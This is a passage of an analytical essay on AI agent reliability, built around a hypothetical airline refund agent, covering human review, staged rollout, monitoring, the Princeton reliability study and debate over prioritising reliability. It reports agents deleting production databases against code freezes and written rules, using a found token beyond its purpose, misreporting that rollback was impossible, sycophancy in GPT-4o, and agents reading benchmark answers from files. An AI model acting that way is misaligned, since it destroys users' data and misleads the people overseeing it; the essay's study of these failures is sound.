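The airline's situation would encourage this. Suppose the agent makes a severe error once in 10,000 requests, and an employee reviews 100 requests a day. The employee would see a severe error about once every 100 working days and approve nearly everything in between. The target of one severe failure in 100,000 requests depends on staff catching nine in ten of these errors. If they begin to skim and catch only three in ten, the airline will have seven severe failures a year instead of one.

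The decline wouldn't show up in the approval records, which look the same whether or not the employee read anything. The airline can measure it by mixing in refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many of them staff reject. Airport security uses this method, adding artificial images of weapons to X-ray scans.

Staff are also more likely to review decisions carefully if they have fewer to approve. The airline might require approval only for large refunds, new bank accounts and cases in which the agent reports low confidence. Each approval request should show the fare rule and the booking details side by side, because an employee who has to open several other programs to check a decision will often just trust it.

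### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose software lets people build apps by instructing AI, deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database of contact details for business executives. Lemkin had been building an app with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything.

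The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recovering the data, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own failure.

The main missing safeguard was a barrier between the development database and the production database, which holds the live data. Without it, an agent doing development work was able to delete production data. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, adds that users could not discuss plans without letting the agent change live code, and that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he announced that Replit had started to separate the two databases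 automatically. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode.

A similar accident happened nine months later at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes it in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent hit a problem with login credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume on the servers of Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

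The agent searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave permission to delete data. The agent used it to delete the production database in nine seconds, which also erased the backups stored with the database. PocketOS had to go back to a three-month-old copy, and the next morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

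Crane had given the agent written rules against destructive actions. When asked afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. It may have made up this explanation, but the deletion shows that written instructions don't guarantee that an agent won't take a forbidden action.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's on the main events but differs on the tokens. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict them, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the website didn't make clear which one to choose. Either way, a customer who wanted to manage web addresses got a token that could destroy the business's data.

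Abdelwahab acknowledges that another safeguard was missing. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that sent the same command directly had no such delay. Railway has since extended the delay to programs and backups, and it is reviewing how it presents tokens. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery and these changes.

In both cases, either of two ordinary measures would have kept the damage minor. Without access to production data, the agents could have deleted only test copies. The owners could have cancelled the deletions if each had taken effect after a delay, with backups stored elsewhere. Neither measure depends on the model behaving well, and engineers used both long before language models existed.

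### Releasing the agent in stages

Even with limits in place, the airline should hand refund requests over to the agent in stages. It can begin with a trial in which the agent's decisions don't take effect, which engineers call shadow mode. Staff decide every request as usual, the agent decides the same requests separately, and the airline compares the results. A senior employee has to settle the disagreements, because sometimes the staff will be wrong.

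Four weeks of this would produce about 7,700 decisions at no risk to customers, more than the 3,000 clean runs that the airline's limit on major failures requires. But some problems can't show up this way. If the agent would have asked the customer a different question than the employee did, nobody knows how the customer would have replied. Fraudsters also have no reason to attack an agent that can't pay them.

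The airline can then give the agent a small share of live requests and increase it in steps. The table shows the number of major failures to expect in four weeks at each stage, if the agent meets the target of one in 1,000 and if it is ten times worse:

| Share of live requests | Requests in four weeks | Major failures at 1 in 1,000 | Major failures at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 0.4 | 4 |
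| 25% | 1,900 | 2 | 19 |
| 100% | 7,700 | 8 | 77 |

Sending the agent only a small share of requests limits the harm it can do, but also slows the collection of evidence. At 5%, collecting 3,000 requests would take more than seven months. The early stage can reveal a serious problem, but it can't confirm that the agent meets its target.

The airline should write down a stopping rule before the rollout starts, because a team that has spent a year on an agent will be tempted to explain away each failure. One reasonable rule for the 5% stage is to stop after any severe failure or after the second major one. An agent that meets the target for major failures would have about a 6% chance of triggering the second part of this rule, while an agent with ten times as many major failures would have a 90% chance.

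The airline also has to be able to stop using the agent. If it has already moved its refund staff to other work, it can't take the requests back, even if its rule requires it to.

### Watching for failures in service

The stopping rule works only if the airline finds out about failures. Customers who don't get a refund may complain, but those who receive too much money seldom do. Staff therefore need to check a random sample of the agent's decisions. If they check 100 a week and the agent has a major failure once in 1,000 requests, they'll find one about every ten weeks. They would quickly notice a jump to one in 20, but could take months to notice a rise to one in 300.

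Other figures respond faster, and the airline can record them every day: how many requests the agent passes to staff, the average refund, the number of tool calls per request and how many customers write again about the same booking. None of these measures failure directly, but if the share of requests passed to staff suddenly halves, the airline should find out whether the requests have become easier or the agent has stopped asking for help.

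Many companies don't seem to watch for such changes. In a survey reported by APMdigest, 41% of organisations said they validate agents by monitoring for drift or anomalies, and 47% said they do so by having people review the agents' outputs.

### When the model changes

An agent that passed every test can start to behave differently when the developer updates the model. In May 2025, OpenAI published a post-mortem on an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI released on 25 April, made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

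OpenAI had followed a staged process. Its standard tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the positive results. It began to withdraw the update three days after release.

A change in training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The trial with users was also poorly suited to detecting flattery, since people tend to like an assistant that agrees with them. Releasing in stages protects a company only against failures that it measures at each stage. An airline that judged its agent by customer satisfaction could fail to notice that the agent was giving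 refunds it didn't owe, because customers would be happy to receive them.

Companies that build their own agents can often choose a fixed version of a model and so avoid surprise updates, until the developer withdraws that version. Even a fixed version can behave differently if the systems that run it develop faults. In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem on three such faults, which had made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks, though the models themselves had not changed. In the worst hour, one of the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

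A newer model may be better on average and still break an agent that worked. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and found that instructions, tests and surrounding software become fitted to one model's behavior. Some teams had to keep an old model running alongside the new one because the new one broke their existing work.

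The airline therefore has to rerun its tests whenever the model changes, and run a short version every day in case something has changed without notice. The full test can take less staff time when it is repeated. Suppose staff have already checked the old version's decisions on 3,000 requests, which took 100 hours at two minutes each. If the new version makes the same decision on 2,910 of them, staff need to check only the other 90, which takes three hours. They should look in particular for correct decisions that became wrong.

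Urgent repairs need the same caution. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some patches that companies rushed out for security flaws discovered by AI caused system failures. When a flaw is dangerous, the airline may have to shorten the stages, but it can still try a patch on a few servers before installing it on all of them.

### What companies do in practice

Companies that have deployed agents mostly keep them under close control. Besides the 20 interviews, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people working on 86 agents that were in use or in pilot trials between July and October 2025. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% fewer than five. Just over half served the company's own employees, who can spot errors more easily than customers and suffer less from them.

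In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, developers restricted the agent by laying out its sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that investigates software faults can read the live system but not change it, so it writes a report for an engineer. Agents that can make changes often make them first in an isolated copy, where a program checks the result. One company gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. Some teams have a second model score each answer, send the low-scoring ones to experts and check a random sample of the rest.

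Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. This is understandable where the right answer emerges only months later, as with insurance claims, but the lack of a fixed test set makes it hard to tell whether a new model is safe to adopt.

The researchers present the study as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as an estimate of how common each practice is. They recruited many participants from their own professional networks, and only 60 answered the question about steps. The sample includes only agents that had reached a trial or full use, so it can't show whether failed projects used the same restrictions. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so companies may now allow longer runs.

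Executives were similarly cautious. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Two companies that sell automation and cloud services sponsored the survey.

Companies are now deciding whether to let automated tests replace human approval of changes to live systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's August 2026 survey. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 56% already allowed some changes based on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

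The 56% consists of 32% who already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were still working towards allowing them.

The fall is also less certain than it looks, because each survey drew on a different, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations that use autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI products, though the figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. In an earlier survey in the series, republished by Machine Learning Times, the share was two thirds, so July may have been unusually high. The 19-point drop in one month probably reflects some real change in these readers' attitudes, but it is not enough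 to conclude that companies in general have changed course.

Respondents had reasons for caution. Among those whose organisations test AI features before release, 61% reported that in the previous year at least one feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. That figure is the share of respondents who reported any such failure, not the share of features that failed, so a company where one feature in 100 failed counts the same as a company where half did.

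## Whether reliability is keeping pace with capability

The airline would need fewer safeguards if each new model were much more reliable than the last. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether this is happening and concluded that about two years of rapid gains in capability had produced only small gains in reliability. Their detailed results, especially on consistency, support part of that conclusion better than their overall score does.

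### How the Princeton study worked

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026.

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and an answer counts only if it matches the expected one. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The other benchmark was the airline half of τ-bench, limited to the 26 tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors. On each benchmark, the team used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it.

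The team ran every task five times in its original form, then tested the agents with paraphrased requests, with tool faults at a rate of 20%, and with changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers relied on these ratings because most customers of commercial models can't see the models' internal probabilities. GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken a rule, for example by refunding too much or skipping an identity check.

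All the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The calibration score, for instance, is 1 minus the calibration error. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives the results for two models released 13 months apart:

| | GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | τ-bench: Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 46.7% → 79.2% | 59.0% → 80.8% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.86 |
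| Consistency in the order of steps | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.65 |
| Calibration | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.78 → 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.69 → 0.88 | 0.83 → 0.92 |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.86 |

The newer model is better on most measures, but it varies the order of its steps more. On GAIA, it is also much worse at telling its successes from its failures.

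### Consistency and model size

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists outcome consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, which means two of its runs on the same question would end differently at least one time in five. Even at 0.84, two runs would end differently at least one time in 12.

Every agent was more consistent in the mix of actions it took than in their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and suggest that the agents need more stable planning. For the airline, many differences in order are harmless, and varying costs are a more practical problem. On GAIA, agents scored between 0.54 and 0.77 for consistency in cost and other resources, which means that each agent's resource use typically varied by a quarter to three fifths of its average. Costs became less predictable on harder questions, partly because Gemini and many Claude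 models took far more actions on them.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to tackle a task and so varies more from run to run. Outcomes can also be consistent simply because an agent keeps failing. The weakest agent solved only 12.9% of GAIA questions, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest because it failed most questions every time. An agent that improves from almost never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes less consistent by this measure, even though it is more useful.

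This suggests that some of the inconsistency could be temporary. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged across the two benchmarks, the four agents with success rates of about 75% to 80% have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87. Ten of the other 11 score between 0.55 and 0.73, and the exception is the weakest agent. As success rates approach 100%, outcome consistency has to rise. But the simple explanation does not cover the order of steps, where some weak agents also score higher than stronger ones, so the researchers may be right about that.

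Models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more reliable than models that did not, but the gain in reliability was smaller than the gain in accuracy. They were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

### Tool faults and rewording

The agents handled broken tools well. On GAIA, ten of the 15 got a perfect score for tool faults after rounding, and only one scored below 0.95. No agent scored below 0.91 for changes in data format.

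Rewording the questions lowered accuracy more, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77, losing nearly a quarter of its accuracy when the wording changed. The agent that scored 1.00 had answered only 34.4% of the original questions correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle a failed connection better than a paraphrased request. One reason may be that a failed connection usually produces an error message that prompts the agent to retry, while a misread request produces no such signal. The type of task also matters. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy to rewording on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and never recover. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from paraphrases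 that changed the question's meaning.

### Confidence and broken rules

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did especially well. The best-calibrated agent on GAIA scored 0.97 for calibration, meaning its stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 3 percentage points. The difference for the worst-calibrated agent was 62 points.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. The airline could pick out Gemini 2.5 Flash's likely failures on GAIA more easily than Gemini 3.5 Flash's, although the older model fails more than twice as often.

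Newer agents also broke fewer rules. The tracker's figures imply that the weakest agent broke at least one rule in about two thirds of its τ-bench runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in about 3%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. For an airline with 100,000 refund requests a year, a 3% rate would still mean 3,000 violations. Most would probably be minor, but the airline can tolerate only one severe failure a year.

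### What the overall score measures

The overall reliability score averages separate scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

Each of the three scores has its own make-up:

| Part of the overall score | What it contains | Weight of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, steps, and costs and other resources | One ninth |
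| Predictability | 1 minus the Brier score | One third |
| Robustness | Tool faults, data formats and rewording | One ninth |

Because of these weights, some large improvements barely change the overall score. If GPT-5.5 became perfectly consistent in its outcomes on GAIA, its overall reliability would rise only from 0.79 to about 0.83. Tool faults and data formats make up two ninths of the score, and most agents were already near the maximum on both. Even the weakest agent, which succeeded on 16.7% of tasks across the two benchmarks, scored 0.69 for reliability, while the top score was 0.87.

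An outside review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, criticises the equal weights and raises the question of whether some of the measures overlap. It gives the example of a bank, which would care much more about severe failures than about varying costs. The weights affect which agent looks best. The top-ranked agent overall averaged 0.84 for rewording across the two benchmarks, while GPT-5.5, in sixth place, averaged 0.95.

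Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between average success rate and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. More capable agents were nearly always more reliable by this score, but the gains were modest. An increase of ten percentage points in success rate went with an increase of about 0.026 in reliability.

About three quarters of that relationship comes from the predictability score, which can rise just because an agent succeeds more often. An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash is close to this pattern. It succeeded on 79.2% of GAIA tasks and scored 0.80 for predictability, and on τ-bench the figures were 80.8% and 0.82. Its discrimination, or how well its confidence separates successes from failures, was barely better than chance on both. Most of its apparent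 gain in predictability over Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore came from its higher success rate.

For some models, such as GPT-5.5, confidence does help predict mistakes. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 62.8% of GAIA tasks and scored 0.80 for predictability, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

Consistency is much more weakly related to capability. Its combined score has a correlation of about 0.54 with success rate, and rises by only about 0.012 for every 10-point increase in success rate. At that rate, an agent that improved from 50% to 80% success would gain less than 0.04 in consistency. The claim that reliability lags is therefore stronger for consistency than for the overall score, where accuracy accounts for much of the improvement.

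### How much depends on a few tasks

The τ-bench results rest on very little data. The tracker's figures appear to come from three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage.

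With so few runs, one task can account for the entire difference between two models' scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 for outcome consistency, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2, scored 0.795 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Those scores correspond to mixed results on five tasks for GPT-5.5 and six for GPT-5.2. The severity score for GPT-5.5 depends on only five runs in which GPT-4o found a violation, and according to the review on PREreview, nobody has fully established how reliably GPT-4o judges harm.

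Other differences between the two models are too large to dismiss so easily. With GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, discrimination from 0.57 to 0.72 and overall reliability from 0.81 to 0.89. On GAIA, however, Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the 15 agents on τ-bench and eighth on GAIA. Using only one benchmark could therefore have led to an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion, depending on which one was chosen.

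The quality of the tasks matters as much as their number. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 for reliability on all 50 original airline tasks and 0.81 on the 26 verified ones. Removing faulty tasks therefore raised the score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 gained by switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released 11 months later. For many agents, predictability improved the most, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

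The scaffold can also distort the results. While preparing the final version of the study, the researchers found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file in their own working directory. Many agents also went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. Such cheating makes an agent look more capable than it is. Another fault made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file, so they looked less capable than they were but perfectly consistent on those tasks. The team fixed these problems, but different scaffolds could still give quite different results. The researchers plan to try Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which many developers use for real work.

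Correcting the formula for outcome consistency made the earlier figures of 30% to 75% out of date, but the reported trend still held.

It is harder to tell whether the scores predict failures in real use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have revealed the weaknesses behind several known incidents, including one in which Replit's agent deleted a database. They suggest, for example, that testing the agent with reworded versions of an instruction not to delete data would have shown whether it obeyed reliably. This is plausible, but they made the argument after the incidents and did not run their tests on the systems involved.

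### The researchers' reasons for doubt

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the first version of the study, give three reasons why they could be wrong.

They accept that their choice of measures is partly subjective. To avoid favouring their own hypothesis, they settled on the list before running the experiments. This helps guard against choosing measures that happen to show slow progress, but it does not make equal weights any more suitable for a particular company.

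The researchers also consider whether reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since users might tolerate unpredictable failures if an agent fails on only 1% of tasks. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for the 99.9% or higher accuracy that unsupervised high-stakes work would need. No agent in their study succeeded on more than about 80% of tasks across the two benchmarks.

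The researchers' most important caveat to their headline is that progress on reliability could be slower than progress on accuracy and still be fast. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would reach a perfect reliability score in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

The two assumptions lead to different forecasts. On τ-bench, the gap between the reliability of Google's Flash models and a perfect score halved in 13 months, from 0.28 to 0.14. If the gap kept shrinking by the same amount, it would close in another 13 months. If it kept halving at the same pace, it would take a little over four years to reach 0.01. One pair of models is too little evidence for either forecast, and a reliability score of 0.99 would not mean that an agent fails on 1% of tasks. Still,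 halving the gap in 13 months is progress, even if accuracy accounts for much of the change.

### Mistakes on easy questions

The tasks in the Princeton study were hard enough that even the best agents failed about a fifth of them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) looked instead at easy questions that leading models were supposed to have mastered.

Vendrow and colleagues took questions from 15 popular benchmarks and corrected or removed the faulty ones. Many of the models' apparent mistakes disappeared, but leading models still got some simple questions wrong, including mathematics problems for primary-school children. When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, developers tend to treat it as solved and move on to harder ones, often assuming that the remaining errors come from wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions.

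Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. For instance, when the researchers asked which of two events in a passage happened second, certain models tended to name the first. A model can therefore solve advanced problems and still have a weakness that no human expert would share.

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones have probably overcome many of those mistakes. The study's lesson about measurement still applies. If 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, nobody can tell from a score of 98% whether a model fails on one valid question in 1,000 or on none.

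### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more random

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors that remain in capable models are systematic or random. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". Of the two airline agents that each succeed on 80% of requests, the one that always fails on group bookings has an incoherence of zero. The random agent has a bias of 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared, and a variance of 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 80%.

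In all the tasks and leading models measured, errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain some of this, but even among runs on the same question, those in which a model happened to reason for longer were more incoherent. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning helped only a little.

Larger models tended to make more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were often at least as incoherent. This agrees with the Princeton finding that larger models are not always more consistent.

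Neither result means that larger models make more random errors in total. Incoherence is the random share of a model's errors, so it can rise while errors become rarer. If a model's systematic errors fall from 30% of tasks to 5% and its random ones from 10% to 5%, the random share doubles from a quarter to a half. Such a model would be better for the airline overall, but the airline couldn't prevent as large a share of the remaining errors by keeping certain requests away from the agent, so voting among several runs would become more useful.

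### Evidence from newer models

On 25 November 2026, Princeton's tracker still covered only the original 15 agents. Its newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or anything later, so the study can't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models follow the trend.

Some other results from 2026 suggest reliability can keep pace with capability. On Sierra's banking benchmark, the best average success rate rose by 11.9 percentage points between March and May, and the share of tasks the best model solved on all four runs rose by 11.3 points. If models had gained mainly by solving more tasks on only some runs, the second figure would have risen much less.

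Resistance to prompt injection, which the Princeton study leaves out, has also improved quickly.

In OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work, however, the length of task that agents completed 50% of the time more than doubled between March and October, while the length they completed 80% of the time hardly rose. These estimates are rough, but they fit the Princeton pattern of capability rising faster than reliability.

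Models with similar average scores can differ widely in consistency, as Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did on the financial auditing benchmark.

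## Whether reliability should come before further capability

If models are becoming more capable faster than they are becoming consistent, a company that uses AI could refuse to give a system any job that it hasn't shown it can do dependably. Developers could move researchers and money from making models more capable to making them more reliable. They could also hold back more capable models until reliability catches up. People describe all of these as putting reliability first, but someone can support strict limits on deployment and still oppose any delay to new models.

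### Who argues for what

Limiting deployment places the fewest demands on developers, who remain free to build whatever they like. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum levels of consistency and safety for an agent to reach before it moves from a restricted trial to real use. They compare this to aviation, where regulators certify an aircraft before it enters service. The required levels would rise with the agent's autonomy. Coding assistants, for example, became popular while still fairly unreliable because programmers check their suggestions before using them. The airline's table of tolerable failure rates is one such limit on deployment.

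Some proposals for redirecting research are more ambitious. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should be "prioritised over performance". Rabanser and colleagues make the more modest proposal that developers design and train agents for reliability as well as capability. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that reliability matters at least as much as capability in determining how people can use AI. It proposes an index of model reliability as a counterpart to Epoch AI's capabilities index.

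The best-known call to hold models back is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on developers to concentrate on improving existing systems, including their accuracy and robustness. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its reasons went well beyond reliability, to the spread of propaganda, the loss of jobs and the possibility that people would lose control of AI. Developers did not pause, and more powerful models followed.

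By 2026 some of those developers were asking for restraint themselves. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other industry leaders called for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) should become relative to people. In their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also insisted that developers must keep building smarter AI.

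*People must remain in control of the future* argues that the limits on superintelligence should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes these two principles and considers them a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The complaint is fair for the first principle, since evolving limits could rise with every new model. The second could be a real constraint, but only if someone other than the developer decides which safeguards are sufficient.

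Both the letter and OpenAI's principles make progress depend on safety in general. A model might meet that condition and still give two customers different answers to the same question, so neither would hold back a model merely for being inconsistent.

### Why predictability might deserve priority

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel. The paper argues that whether anyone could have foreseen the failure matters more than explaining it afterwards, and that several things people want from AI depend on such foresight.

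One argument for putting reliability first is that people should trust a system as much as its performance warrants, and they can't do that if they can't anticipate its mistakes. They will either check everything, which wastes the system's good work, or check too little.

Legal liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen a harm and avoided it by acting differently. The paper suggests asking whether any available and reasonably diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the developer never used one. Under that test, a developer could not escape responsibility by choosing not to look for possible harms. But if no such method could have predicted the failure, the person it harmed might have no claim.

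Control means being able to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour. An airline employee can cancel a wrong refund only if something alerts them in time. Without such an alert, having a person in charge may only create a false sense of security. Safety similarly depends on prediction, because a rule that rejects dangerous jobs needs an estimate of each job's danger before it starts.

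These arguments show that people need some predictability, but not that more predictability is always worth a loss of performance. The paper's detailed discussion is more cautious than its slogan. It favors the more predictable of two systems when all else is equal, and recommends looking for the best trade-off between good results and predictable ones.

The airline could work out that trade-off in money. Suppose one agent handles 99% of requests correctly but gives no warning of its mistakes, while another handles only 90% correctly but flags every request it would get wrong. Over 100,000 requests, the first agent makes 1,000 errors. The second makes none, but passes 10,000 requests to staff, which costs $30,000 at $3 each. The less capable agent is the better choice if an error costs more than $30 on average. The airline loses $300 when it wrongly refuses a refund, so it should choose predictability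 for those decisions, but a company that uses AI to suggest headlines probably shouldn't.

### Whether capability will bring reliability anyway

One objection is that reliability needs no special attention because sufficiently capable models will have it. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would be reliable. They compare this to fairness, since a system that never makes mistakes can't make more of them about one group of people than another. But they consider the point close to irrelevant in practice, because today's agents are far from perfect and researchers keep inventing harder tests as models improve.

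The part of this reply about harder tests is less convincing for a fixed job. The airline's refund requests don't become harder when researchers publish a new benchmark. If models keep improving, an agent might become so accurate at refunds that the airline has little reason to measure consistency separately. The reply is more convincing for general-purpose agents, because people give them harder work as they improve. Sinha and colleagues also showed that small gains in accuracy per step let agents complete much longer tasks. Users may therefore use the improvement to assign longer tasks rather than to reduce failures.

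An AI system that can do a task may not do it dependably. *AI's Reliability Gap* describes Human-in-Loop-Bench, which removes or contradicts information an agent needs, so the agent must notice the problem and ask a simulated user. When the benchmark first appeared, models solved about 75% to 89% of tasks at least once in three attempts with complete information, but only 4% to 24% when information was missing or contradictory. On another benchmark, SusVibes, the best combination of model and coding tool wrote working code for 72.6% of tasks, but secure code for only 29%. Newer models have probably improved on these results, but the gaps show how an agent could do well in a test with complete information and then disappoint a customer who writes vague instructions.

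The essay's figure for repeated success on TaxBench, a test of tax work, is weaker evidence. The essay gives GPT-5.5 Pro an average success rate of about 78% and a 29% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The 29% equals 78% raised to the fifth power. Either the model had much the same chance of success on every task, which would be unusual, or someone calculated the 29% from the average instead of measuring it. If it was calculated, it adds no information beyond the average success rate.

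The essay also argues that reliability improves more slowly than capability, by comparing progress on realistic office tasks with progress on a general index of intelligence. But the office results are average success rates, which the essay treats as a measure of capability. They show that models were improving more slowly at messy work, which matters to employers, but not that models had become less dependable relative to what they could do.

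### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. OpenAI argues that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

The harm done by limiting deployment depends on who or what does the job in the meantime. Suppose the airline's staff make one severe error in 5,000 refund requests, or 20 a year, and an existing agent would make one in 10,000, or 10 a year. If the airline waits a year for an agent that makes one severe error in 100,000 requests, rather than using the existing agent until then, it accepts ten additional severe errors. Requiring an agent to be much more reliable than the people now doing the work can therefore cause the harm the requirement is meant to prevent.

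That comparison leaves out one advantage of human staff. Their mistakes are scattered, because different people misread different rules, whereas one flaw in an agent can affect thousands of customers in an afternoon. The airline might therefore reasonably require the agent to do better than its staff, though not a hundred times better.

Holding back more capable models would delay every use of them, including those for which they are already dependable enough. For example, a mathematician can use a model that fails nine times in ten if a computer checks each proof. A general delay would also slow some improvements in reliability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. It attributes the gain to new training techniques for robustness, so greater capability alone didn't produce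 it, but users received the improvement in a more capable model.

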